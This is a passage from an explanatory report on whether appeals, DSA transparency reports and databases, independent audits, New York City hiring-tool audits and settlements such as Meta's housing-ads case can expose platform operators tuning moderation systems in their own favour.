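An outsider who knows only the reversal rate can't work out *e*, because *a* and *b* are also unknown. The operator can influence both. Suppose it tunes the classifier so that 10% of removals are wrong, and also makes the appeal form so tedious that only 10% of the wrongly affected users complete it. If users whose removals were correct appeal at the same rate as before, 1,000 out of 2,800 appeals succeed. The error rate has doubled, but the reversal rate has risen only from 34.5% to 35.7%.

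The same problem affects the totals for the whole EU. Users contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million, according to Commission figures that Isalia Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe. Those corrections are a good argument for having appeals, but the 30% covers only contested decisions and may not match the error rate for all decisions.

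When few decisions are appealed, the outcomes of those appeals may not show how many of the other decisions were wrong. In 2023, for example, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied about 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 81.7% of the appealed denials.

Multiplying the two percentages shows that appeals overturned about 9.6% of all denials. Nobody challenged 88.3% of them. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 9.6%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong. This range assumes that the appeals were decided correctly. Some denials may have been reasonable until a doctor sent in a missing document, and insurers decide the first round of appeals themselves. The high reversal rate is a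 good reason to investigate the unchallenged denials, but it can't show how many of them were wrong.

### What never reaches an appeal

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. The DSA requires a platform to send a statement of reasons when it ranks a post lower for breaking its rules, but an operator that demotes posts secretly won't send one. Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about demoted content since March 2026, but only people who notice a demotion can bring one. A secret boost is even less likely to lead to an appeal. When Twitter multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts, other users lost some of their audience but received no decision they could contest.

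People who benefit from a classifier's mistakes have no reason to complain. An advertiser that Meta allowed to collect hundreds of fraud strikes, for example, is unlikely to ask for a stricter review. The DSA partly fixes this by letting people appeal when a platform leaves up something they reported. Platforms had broken their own rules by leaving up most of the scam posts that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed through such appeals. Such cases can reveal favoured accounts, but only if someone sees the content, reports it and appeals when the platform refuses to remove it.

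Dispute bodies also decide one case at a time. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a decision fits the platform's own policies, with reference to human rights, and makes no general observations about policy in its rulings. If a classifier wrongly removes 400 posts critical of its operator and 80 of the people who posted them appeal, the body might reverse all 80 decisions without anyone noticing what the posts have in common. The platform could restore those 80 posts, keep the tuned classifier running and leave the other 320 down.

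The 80 appeals could reveal the tuning if someone recorded what each post was about. In the example from the first section, the classifier wrongly removed 20 critical posts before the tuning, which would have led to about four appeals. A jump from four to 80 would be easy to see in a separate count of appeals about posts criticising the operator, but probably not in the platform's total.

### How to turn appeals into evidence

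The most useful addition would be to review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. If reviewers looked at 1,000 random removals from the platform with a 5% error rate, they would expect to find about 50 mistakes. They could be about 95% confident that their estimate was within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, regardless of who tends to appeal. This is feasible, since Appeals Centre Europe already makes more than 10,000 decisions a year.

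A regulator or a dispute body would have to draw the sample, because an operator could leave out the worst cases. The sample would need to include posts that the platform left up or ranked lower, as well as those it removed. It should also include extra posts from critics, rivals and large advertisers, who would barely appear in an ordinary random sample. Reviewers shouldn't know what the platform decided, because they may tend to agree with it.

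Dispute bodies could learn more from the appeals they already handle by asking the platform, in each case, for the classifier's score, the threshold, the model version and whether a person took part in the decision. If the threshold for posts criticising the operator differed from the usual one, a few dozen cases might be enough to show it. The platform could lie, but that would be a specific false statement that a leak or a court case could expose.

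A successful appeal should also lead the platform to look for other posts that the same rule or image bank removed. After the Colombian case, the Oversight Board similarly recommended that Meta reassess banked images when users often win appeals against their removal. When a platform sends a dispute body no content, the body should keep publishing the defaults separately, and regulators could treat repeated failures to send content as a reason to inspect the platform's records.

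The Commission has a chance to consider such changes. On 4 December 2026 it asked for evidence for its evaluation of the DSA, which covers both internal complaints and out-of-court disputes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

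## Can transparency reports be trusted?

Appeals reveal little about decisions that nobody contests. The DSA requires platforms to publish information about these decisions too, which outsiders could search for patterns, but the operator writes nearly all of it.

### What platforms must publish

Google pioneered transparency reports in 2010 with figures on governments' requests for data, and other companies followed. Zornetta (2026) recounts in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that critics have long regarded such reports as public relations, because companies chose what to disclose and outsiders could not verify it. The DSA removed much of the companies' choice over what to disclose.

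The largest services now report twice a year and most others once. Since July 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required them to use a common template and publish within two months of the end of each period. Reports must include how many notices of illegal content the service received, how many posts it restricted on its own initiative, and how accurate its automated systems are. An operator can correct a report if it marks the new version and keeps the old one available. Snap, which owns Snapchat, published its report for the second half of 2025 in February 2026 and version 2.0 on 1 April.

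Platforms must also send a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. Its home page lists 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms in six months. Platforms described 43% of the decisions in these statements as fully automated. The most common reason given was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which a reader learns very little.

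The largest platforms must also keep a searchable repository of the ads they show and who paid for them, until a year after each ad last appears. If a platform removes an ad for breaking the law or the platform's rules, the repository leaves out the ad's content and the advertiser's name but must still include the reasons for the removal.

### One database entry, field by field

Suppose the social network from the first section removes the angry billing complaint as harassment. The European Commission's *API and Schema* defines the main fields of the database entry for that removal.

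| Field | What the network might enter | What the database checks |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | The option is on the list |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions | The option is on the list |
| Rule and explanation | The harassment rule, and why the post broke it | The text is present and not too long |
| Facts and circumstances | "Our systems detected abusive language" | The text is present and not too long |
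| Category | Cyber violence | The option is on the list |
| Type of content | Text | The option is on the list |
| Dates of the post and the removal | Two dates | The dates are in the right format |
| Countries affected | All EU countries | The country codes are valid |
| What prompted the decision | Own voluntary initiative | The option is on the list |
| Automated detection | Yes | The answer is yes or no |
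| Automated decision | Fully automated | The option is on the list |
| Reference number | The network's own number for the entry | The network hasn't used it before |

The network fills in all of these fields. The database adds only its own identifiers, the network's name and the time the entry arrived. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it also runs consistency checks, but that the database doesn't contain the posts, so the Commission can't compare an entry with the post. Researchers may be able to get the content through a separate procedure.

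There is no field for the classifier's score, the threshold, the model version or whether the author was on an exemption list. The network can report whether the account belonged to a business or a private person, but it doesn't have to.

An operator could therefore tune its classifier without lying in a single entry. In the earlier example, the operator wrongly removed 400 posts that criticised it. It could truthfully record each one as a text that an automated system had found and removed under the harassment rule. Nobody reading those entries could tell that the posts all criticised the operator.

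Favours are even harder to detect, because only restrictions produce entries. A scam ad left up because its buyer spends a lot doesn't appear, and neither does a boost for the owner's posts.

Anyone who wants to study changes over several years also has to save the data before public access ends. The public can search entries for six months and download the daily files for 18 months. The Commission then moves the files to an internal archive and keeps only summary statistics public, for five years.

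### Two accounts of the same decisions

A platform's report and its database entries should describe the same decisions, so outsiders can at least compare them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for eight large social networks in the second half of 2025, the first period under the common template. It uses all 630 million statements the eight submitted to the database. The table shows how often each platform reported acting on its own initiative against violations of its terms and conditions.

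| Platform | Database entries (millions) | Actions in its report (millions) | Reported actions per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.9 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | About 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | About 29 |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 | 29.95 | About 180 |
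| X | None | 20.87 | – |

Mislabelling may explain part of Snapchat's gap. In the database, Snapchat attributed about 1.76 million actions to notices of illegal content, compared with only 2,961 in its report, so it may have taken some of these actions on its own initiative. But Snapchat's database entries total only 2.45 million, so more than 17 million reported actions have no entry.

X's entries are the strangest. X submitted about 220,000, all about illegal content, and labelled almost all of that content synthetic media. It reported making practically every decision without automation and on the same day the content was created, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X sent nothing on 52 days, and it submitted half of its entries more than 30 days after the decision, although the DSA requires platforms to submit them "without undue delay".

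Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark any of their entries in the DSA Transparency Database as fully automated. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) had already found widespread inconsistencies in the 353 million entries from the database's first 100 days.

The gaps could have innocent causes: the two accounts may come from different teams, follow different interpretations of the rules, or count actions differently. For example, one may count the removal of ten copies of a picture as one action and the other as ten. Trujillo and colleagues note that the data can't show which explanation is right or which account is closer to the truth. The gaps aren't evidence of self-serving tuning, but they would make it easier to hide, because a few hundred deleted complaints would be hard to notice when 17 million actions can be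 missing.

Matching figures wouldn't prove much either, because an operator could leave the same removals out of both sets of figures. Users could help detect this if platforms had to print the database reference number on each removal notice, so that people could look up their own removals. If 300 randomly chosen users all found theirs, an outsider could be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of removals were missing.

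The database may also be too coarse to show real changes. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion entries from the eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. It found no significant change in the platforms' reported moderation, although TikTok had created new automatic measures for the elections. Either the platforms' measures had little effect or the entries didn't capture that effect. A tuned harassment classifier would affect far fewer posts, so its effect would probably be even harder to see.

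### How Facebook's moderation can be 100% accurate

For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported that its automated moderation had an accuracy of 100% and a recall, the share of violations that the system catches, of 52%. Both figures can be right because most posts break no rules. Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 posts are violations, and the system catches 520 of them and wrongly flags 22 other posts. It has missed 480 violations, so it has made 502 mistakes in total. Its accuracy is therefore 99.95%, which rounds to 100%, even though it missed almost half of the violations.

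YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads. It is hard to believe that one company's systems miss nearly everything in users' content and nearly nothing in ads. YouTube may well have measured two different things, and if so, readers can't compare the figures.

The law requires the largest platforms to break these figures down by official EU language. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country instead, and Pinterest did neither. A breakdown by language would help outsiders find a classifier that works badly in Bulgarian, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier works badly for the operator's critics.

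Reported removal times also need careful reading. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) points out that platforms measure removal delays from when someone notifies them. A post removed an hour after the first notice therefore has a reported delay of one hour, even if it had already circulated for a month.

The European Commission has made mismatches between transparency reports and its database easier to find. The reporting template uses the same categories as the database so that people can compare the two at scale, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). On 2 December 2026, the Commission held a workshop with the largest platforms and search engines and with national regulators. Participants discussed data quality, category labels and inconsistencies between the reports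 and the database, and said they were willing to publish the most accurate data possible. The Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* mentions no deadline for fixing the problems.

Trujillo and colleagues want clearer definitions and automatic checks on every report before publication. These checks would catch a missing column or a wrong language code, but not a false number in the right format.

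### Errors in Facebook's data for researchers

A researcher has found a serious error by comparing a company's own publications. Starting in 2020, Facebook gave academics a large dataset on the links that people saw and shared, through a research partnership called Social Science One. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the dataset didn't match a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings the company couldn't detect.

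The error meant that researchers had been drawing conclusions about all American users from data on only the more politically engaged half, who probably share different links from the rest. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical fault, and there is no public evidence that the error was deliberate. But the researchers had worked with the data for more than a year, and they could hardly have found the error from the dataset alone.

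Meta also hired the accounting firm EY to examine its content enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021. In May 2022 EY concluded that Meta had stated the figures fairly and that its internal controls worked. This is decent evidence that Meta didn't invent its numbers.

EY's assessment of Meta's enforcement report is better evidence that the numbers were accurate than that Meta treated users alike. The report had no separate figures for the accounts on Meta's cross-check lists, so EY could approve every number without assessing the lists. An accountant can confirm that a company followed its own measurement method, but the company chooses what to measure. The yearly independent audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act cover much more.

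### How Meta cleaned up its Ad Library

An operator can influence what outsiders find in an advertising repository, even though a repository seems harder to manipulate than a report because outsiders can search it and see the ads. Meta's Ad Library, launched in 2018, lets anyone search the ads on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. At the end of December 2025, Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* used internal documents to describe how Meta had influenced what those searches found.

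In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about scam ads on Meta's platforms, including fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking unverified ones.

Meta had realised that the regulators were searching its Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. Meta's teams wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" by officials and reporters.

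Within a few months, according to one memo, the staff found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator from Japan's ruling party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Meta's staff cited the remark as a sign of success. Japan did not introduce the verification rule, though that doesn't prove that the clean-up changed the government's mind.

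Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Its staff compiled long lists of keywords for each country to "mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which hid the scam ads it had already blocked. Its systems rechecked ads for violations whenever they appeared in a new search. Managers had proposed removing keyword search, but Meta kept it because it feared regulators' reaction.

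Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading, because Meta had removed the ads from its platforms, not just from the search results. He argued that when fewer scam ads show up in the library, there are fewer on the platform.

Stone is right that the removals were real, and each one may have saved someone money. But the search results no longer showed how common scams were. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches would find 500 of them. If the operator deletes those 500, the regulators will find none, even though 9,500 remain. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

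The EU's rule on removed ads might make such a clean-up easier to notice. A regulator's keyword search would probably miss an ad whose content was no longer in the repository, but the number of entries giving reasons for removal should rise. A regulator could also collect ads without relying on the company's search tool. Taiwan has developed its own AI system to scan the ads on Meta's platforms.

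### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million, partly over its advertising repository. The Commission found that the repository was slow to use and left out important information, such as an ad's content and topic and the legal entity that had paid for it. It also found that X's blue checkmark misled users, since anyone could buy it without X properly verifying who they were, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. In February 2026, X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

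Outsiders could see all three failings. The Commission didn't have to show that X had published false figures, which would probably have required internal records. The fine gives platforms a reason to publish complete repositories, but it is weaker evidence that the Commission could catch a platform that published a complete but false account.

### What US federal buyers can demand

A large customer can also demand information as a condition of buying an AI system. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

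In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain from vendors, at minimum, an acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and a technical summary of the model, system or data. Agencies can ask for more, including information about system prompts, bias test results, and changes another company has made to the model. They are supposed to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

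Some of this would help expose self-serving tuning. If an agency had asked for Grok's system prompt in February 2025, it would have found the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. But the basic package doesn't have to include the prompt, and vendors give the documents to the agency, not the public. The rules also cover only language models, so they wouldn't apply to a program like the one that falsely accused Michigan's unemployed.

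The main objection is that the government decides what counts as neutral. Trump's order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, and many Americans would not call that a neutral position. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the order would push companies to change their models to suit the administration. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for shutting the system down. The vendor would be safer shifting the model's answers towards the government's views, and it might then sell the same model to everyone else.

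The order doesn't openly require any such shift, and a vendor could disclose its instructions and leave its answers unchanged. But a company that wants the next contract may make the shift without being explicitly asked. The government could avoid much of this problem by requiring vendors to publish their system prompts and test results, instead of having officials judge whether the answers are neutral. Voters, rivals and journalists could then judge the answers, even when the government had asked for the slant.

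### What a report would need to expose tuning

Transparency reports mostly count decisions. To expose tuning, they would also have to describe the settings that an operator can change.

For each rule, a report should give both the threshold and the resulting error rates, because a score of 0.8 may mean something different after the operator retrains the model. The report should also list every group that has a different threshold. Exact thresholds could help spammers, so an operator might reasonably give those to the regulator and publish only the list of groups. Such a list would have shown that Meta treated some big advertisers more gently, but it wouldn't have revealed the limit on revenue lost to enforcement unless Meta also had to report such business limits.

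Operators should report how many accounts are on each exemption list, why they were added, how many of their flagged posts stayed up, and for how long. They can do this without naming the accounts, so Meta's reasons for keeping secret who is in its cross-check program would be a poor reason to withhold these figures.

A change log should record each change to the model, thresholds, system prompt, exemption lists and labelling guidance, with the date, the person responsible and the measured effect. Outsiders could compare the dates with jumps in appeals or removals. With such a log, Twitter would have had to record the multiplier for Musk's posts or omit it, and omitting it would have been a specific falsehood that any engineer involved could have exposed.

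The most valuable addition to transparency reports would be error rates for each group, measured on random samples of decisions. Someone other than the operator should choose the groups and draw the samples, as with the sampling of decisions that nobody appealed.

A sample of 100 posts from each group would normally reveal a difference as large as the one in the first section's example. Smaller differences require much larger samples. If the operator wrongly removed 2% of critical posts and 1% of the rest, reviewers would need about 2,300 posts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The platform in the example has only 2,000 lawful critical posts, so reviewers would have to combine several reporting periods, and the operator could keep using the tuned classifier in the meantime.

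## What do independent audits examine?

An auditor could draw the samples that a transparency report lacks. Unlike users, journalists and most researchers, auditors can also go inside the company. Whether they find tuning that serves the operator depends on whether they examine documents and procedures, measured outcomes, or the running model.

An auditor of the social network that removed the angry billing complaint could read the harassment policy, the guidance for labellers and the record of who approved each version of the classifier. These would reveal the tuning only if someone had written it down and the network handed over the relevant document. Meta did write down its limit on revenue lost to scam enforcement, but an auditor would have had to know to ask for it.

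The auditor could instead take a sample of the network's decisions, have outsiders relabel the posts, and compare the error rates for critics and everyone else. This audit of outcomes would find that critics lose 20% of their lawful posts, whether the cause is the model, a special threshold or the human reviewers. Testing the running model, for example with pairs of posts that differ only in whether they name the network, would help locate the cause, but it would miss anything that happens after the model scores a post.

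### How a DSA audit works

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor and signs the contract. The auditing firm can't have sold the company other services on the audited matters in the previous twelve months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't take a fee that depends on the result.

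Auditors have broad formal rights of access. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) entitles the auditing firm to all the data it needs, including personal data, and to the platform's systems, test environments, staff and premises. The platform may not influence the audit's methods or sample. An auditor could therefore ask for every threshold and exemption list that the platform leaves out of its transparency reports.

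For each duty, the auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with a level of confidence the regulation calls high but not absolute. One negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative. According to an article in Compact (2026) by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, 19 platforms got a negative opinion in the second year of audits, and only one, the webcam site Stripchat, got a fully positive one. Yet only 6% of the verdicts on individual duties were negative, down from 11% the year before. The drop could mean that platforms were complying better or that auditors had become more lenient.

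A platform whose audit is not positive has a month to set out what it will do about the recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), for example, responds to recommendations about the summary and translations of its terms, its system for reporting illegal content and the transparency of its recommender systems. A platform must publish its audit within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential parts.

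The platform also strongly influences what counts as compliance, because it gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor itself, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor considers poor, the verdict is supposed to be "positive with comments". If a platform's benchmark were that at least 90% of its harassment classifier's removals are correct, the tuned classifier in the first section would pass, because its precision fell only from 91% to 90.7%. The first audit reports did at least make some of these benchmarks public, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam.

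Auditors also set a materiality threshold, below which an error is too small to affect the verdict. In the audit report published by X (2025), the auditor sets out to check whether the service complies "in all material respects". A few hundred wrongly deleted complaints among more than 100,000 removals might easily fall below the threshold.

The rules on testing leave the auditor a lot of discretion. Auditors must test the platform's internal controls, meaning the checks it runs on itself, but they need to test the algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider such tests necessary. The regulation's preamble suggests much more, including reproducing the platform's accuracy figures independently and testing systems in live use. Doing all of that separately for critics and non-critics would probably reveal the tuning, but an auditor who trusts the paperwork can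 mostly rely on it instead.

### What auditors tested on four platforms

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. The table shows how the auditors checked two duties that depend on algorithms: giving users a real choice over their recommendations, and not showing minors ads based on profiling.

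| Platform | Choice over recommendations | Ads shown to minors |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared the recommendations before and after changing the options | Reported checking how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure |
| Facebook and Instagram | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Accepted the age that users had stated |
| TikTok | Couldn't get enough evidence about changes to the system over the whole period | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |

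YouTube's auditors came closest to testing the running system, although they didn't report how much difference the options made. The check on Facebook and Instagram could show that a setting existed, but not that it worked. KPMG was the most open about what it couldn't establish, and it gave TikTok negative conclusions on those points. The other platforms passed, although the evidence for them was no stronger. This could discourage auditors who want to keep a client from admitting what they couldn't establish.

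None of these checks would have detected a classifier that deleted critics' posts. The public versions of the reports leave out confidential annexes, so the auditors may have tested more than outsiders can see. But the methods named in the reports come from financial auditing: inspecting records, watching a procedure, interviewing managers, getting confirmation from third parties and repeating a control to see if it works. These methods suit a ledger, which stays the same until someone changes it, but a recommender system keeps retraining, so a correct result may no longer hold two months later.

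Relying on a platform's own account of its algorithm is also risky. Solarova and colleagues cite a test of TikTok using accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with "You commented on similar videos."

The auditors were even more cautious about systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to minors. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all nineteen first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process and whether its paperwork matched the law.

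Article 14 of the DSA gives auditors a reason to look for favouritism, because it requires platforms to enforce their terms objectively. An auditor could test for this by comparing how often a platform wrongly removes posts about itself with how often it wrongly removes posts about its rivals. KPMG (2026) reports that audits of content moderation and transparency reporting remain challenging, although audit results are improving overall.

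### When an auditor contradicts its client

Paid auditors sometimes reach conclusions their clients dislike. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

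FTI's first negative verdict is more impressive than its second, because by the time of the second the Commission had reached a similar preliminary finding, in March 2026, and agreeing with Pornhub would have been more awkward than disagreeing. *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission also faulted three other pornography sites, saying that all four had put commercial concerns ahead of the risks to minors. One of the three was Stripchat, the only platform with a fully positive audit. The audit and the investigation may have covered different periods, and the Commission's findings aren't final, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely heavily on a clean audit.

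X, formerly Twitter, responded to criticism from the same firm, FTI, by replacing it. In 2024 FTI gave X negative verdicts on how it assessed and reduced systemic risks. For example, X said it had assessed its data-related risks separately but never produced the assessment. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, pointing out that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with them. For the second audit X hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating.

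BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. As a result, outsiders lose an independent opinion on the duties where regulators already suspect a problem. X may have had other reasons to change firms, but of the nineteen companies and services that had published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress had changed firms.

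### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes the measurement that auditors must use. Since July 2023, employers in the city may let an automated tool largely decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of candidates that the tool selects from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and from combinations such as Hispanic women. Dividing a group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio:

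$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}.$$

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 could keep using the tool as long as it published the figure, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

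This audit could expose tuning against women without anyone reading the code, but not tuning against trade union members or people who had once sued the employer, because nobody calculates a ratio for those groups. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. An employer can rely on an audit that pools its data with other employers', so one employer's unusual threshold might not be visible in the average.

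Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 and notices to candidates for 13. The study couldn't establish how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply. If an employer decides it doesn't, it has nothing to post, and its website looks the same as that of an employer that ignores the law.

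In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know whether software rejected them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls didn't reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies for compliance and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

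Those 17 cases weren't confirmed violations, but the gap suggests that the department didn't check very carefully. A precise metric is little use if the operator decides whether the law applies and the regulator doesn't review that decision.

### The settlement on Meta's housing ads

The best model of an outcome audit comes from a housing discrimination case that the US Justice Department filed against Meta and settled on the same day in June 2022. The department alleged that Meta let advertisers target housing ads by characteristics such as race and sex, and that its algorithms also used such characteristics to decide which users in the targeted audience saw an ad. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads.

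The two sides then agreed on a number to measure. For each ad, Meta compares the people eligible to see it, given the advertiser's choices, with the impressions, meaning the times it appeared on someone's screen. If a group *g* makes up a share *e* of the eligible audience and receives a share *d* of the impressions, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |d_g - e_g|.$$

The variance is the share of impressions that would have to go to a different group for the impressions to match the make-up of the eligible audience. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 62% of the impressions, the variance is 12%. Meta doesn't ask American users for their race, so it estimates the racial make-up of an audience from surnames and postcodes.

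Meta built the Variance Reduction System to lower this number. While an ad runs, the system repeatedly measures who has seen it and adjusts how the ad competes in Meta's auctions. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results. Meta had to give the firm any information it needed, and a federal court could settle disputes over access. Guidehouse verified in its early reports that Meta was meeting its targets. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, so the settlement gave outsiders no lasting right to have the figures checked.

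The arrangement is stronger than a DSA audit because the government helped set the benchmark, everyone knew the passing score in advance, and the reviewer measured what happened to the ads instead of whether Meta had a policy about them. But Guidehouse still worked largely from Meta's data, and a check like this would be worth much less if the operator falsified the data.

The chosen metric also had weaknesses. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying ads. They found that it reduced variance but that advertisers paid more for each person they reached. The metric counts impressions, so showing an ad ten times to one woman counts the same as showing it once to ten women. Meta could also meet the target by showing an ad less to the favoured group without showing it more to anyone else.

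The target also counts ads, regardless of how many people see them. Meta could therefore have met it by applying the system to small advertisers and leaving out some large ones. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta did this, but anyone designing a similar test should assume that an operator will look for the cheapest way to pass.

A regulator could set a comparable limit for moderation. For example, it could require that a platform's rate of wrongly removing posts that criticise it be no more than one percentage point above the rate for other posts. The tuned classifier from the first section would fail, since it wrongly removes 20% of critical posts and 1% of others. The hard part would be agreeing on which removals were wrong, a problem that doesn't arise when counting impressions.

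### Oracle's review of TikTok

The software company Oracle reviews TikTok's code and is also a part-owner of TikTok. It began examining the code in 2022 as part of TikTok's attempt to convince the US government that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, couldn't use the app against Americans. In 2024 the government told a federal appeals court that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years.

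On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American service, as a 2024 law required for the app to stay available. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each own 15% of it, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and decides what to moderate. Oracle stores the algorithm and the data, helps review the source code, and audits whether the venture complies with the national security terms of the deal.

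Oracle has deep access to the running system, but its audit is about foreign control and data security. Oracle could truthfully report that no one in China had altered the algorithm and still not address whether the new owners had tuned it in their own favour. If Oracle did check for that, it would be auditing a company it partly owns. Many users were suspicious from the start because Oracle's co-founder and chairman, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump.

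Within days of the takeover, users complained that they couldn't upload videos criticising the government's immigration raids, or that the videos got no views. Some also couldn't send the word "Epstein" in private messages. TikTok denied censoring them and blamed a power failure at an American data centre. On 26 January Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced a review of whether TikTok had broken state law by suppressing content critical of Trump.

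TikTok's explanation is plausible, since a failure at a data centre could easily stop uploads and view counters. Users who posted about immigration raids were also more likely than users who posted recipes to interpret a failed upload as censorship. An auditor with the upload logs could check the explanation. If the power failure was to blame, political and non-political videos uploaded at the same time through the same servers should have failed about equally often. The auditor could publish the two failure rates without revealing anything about the algorithm.

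### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Auditors who depend on their clients for future work have a reason to be lenient. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, and such firms can also hope to sell large technology companies other services once the restrictions end. FTI's findings on Pornhub show that auditors aren't always lenient, but X's response to FTI shows that criticizing a client is risky.

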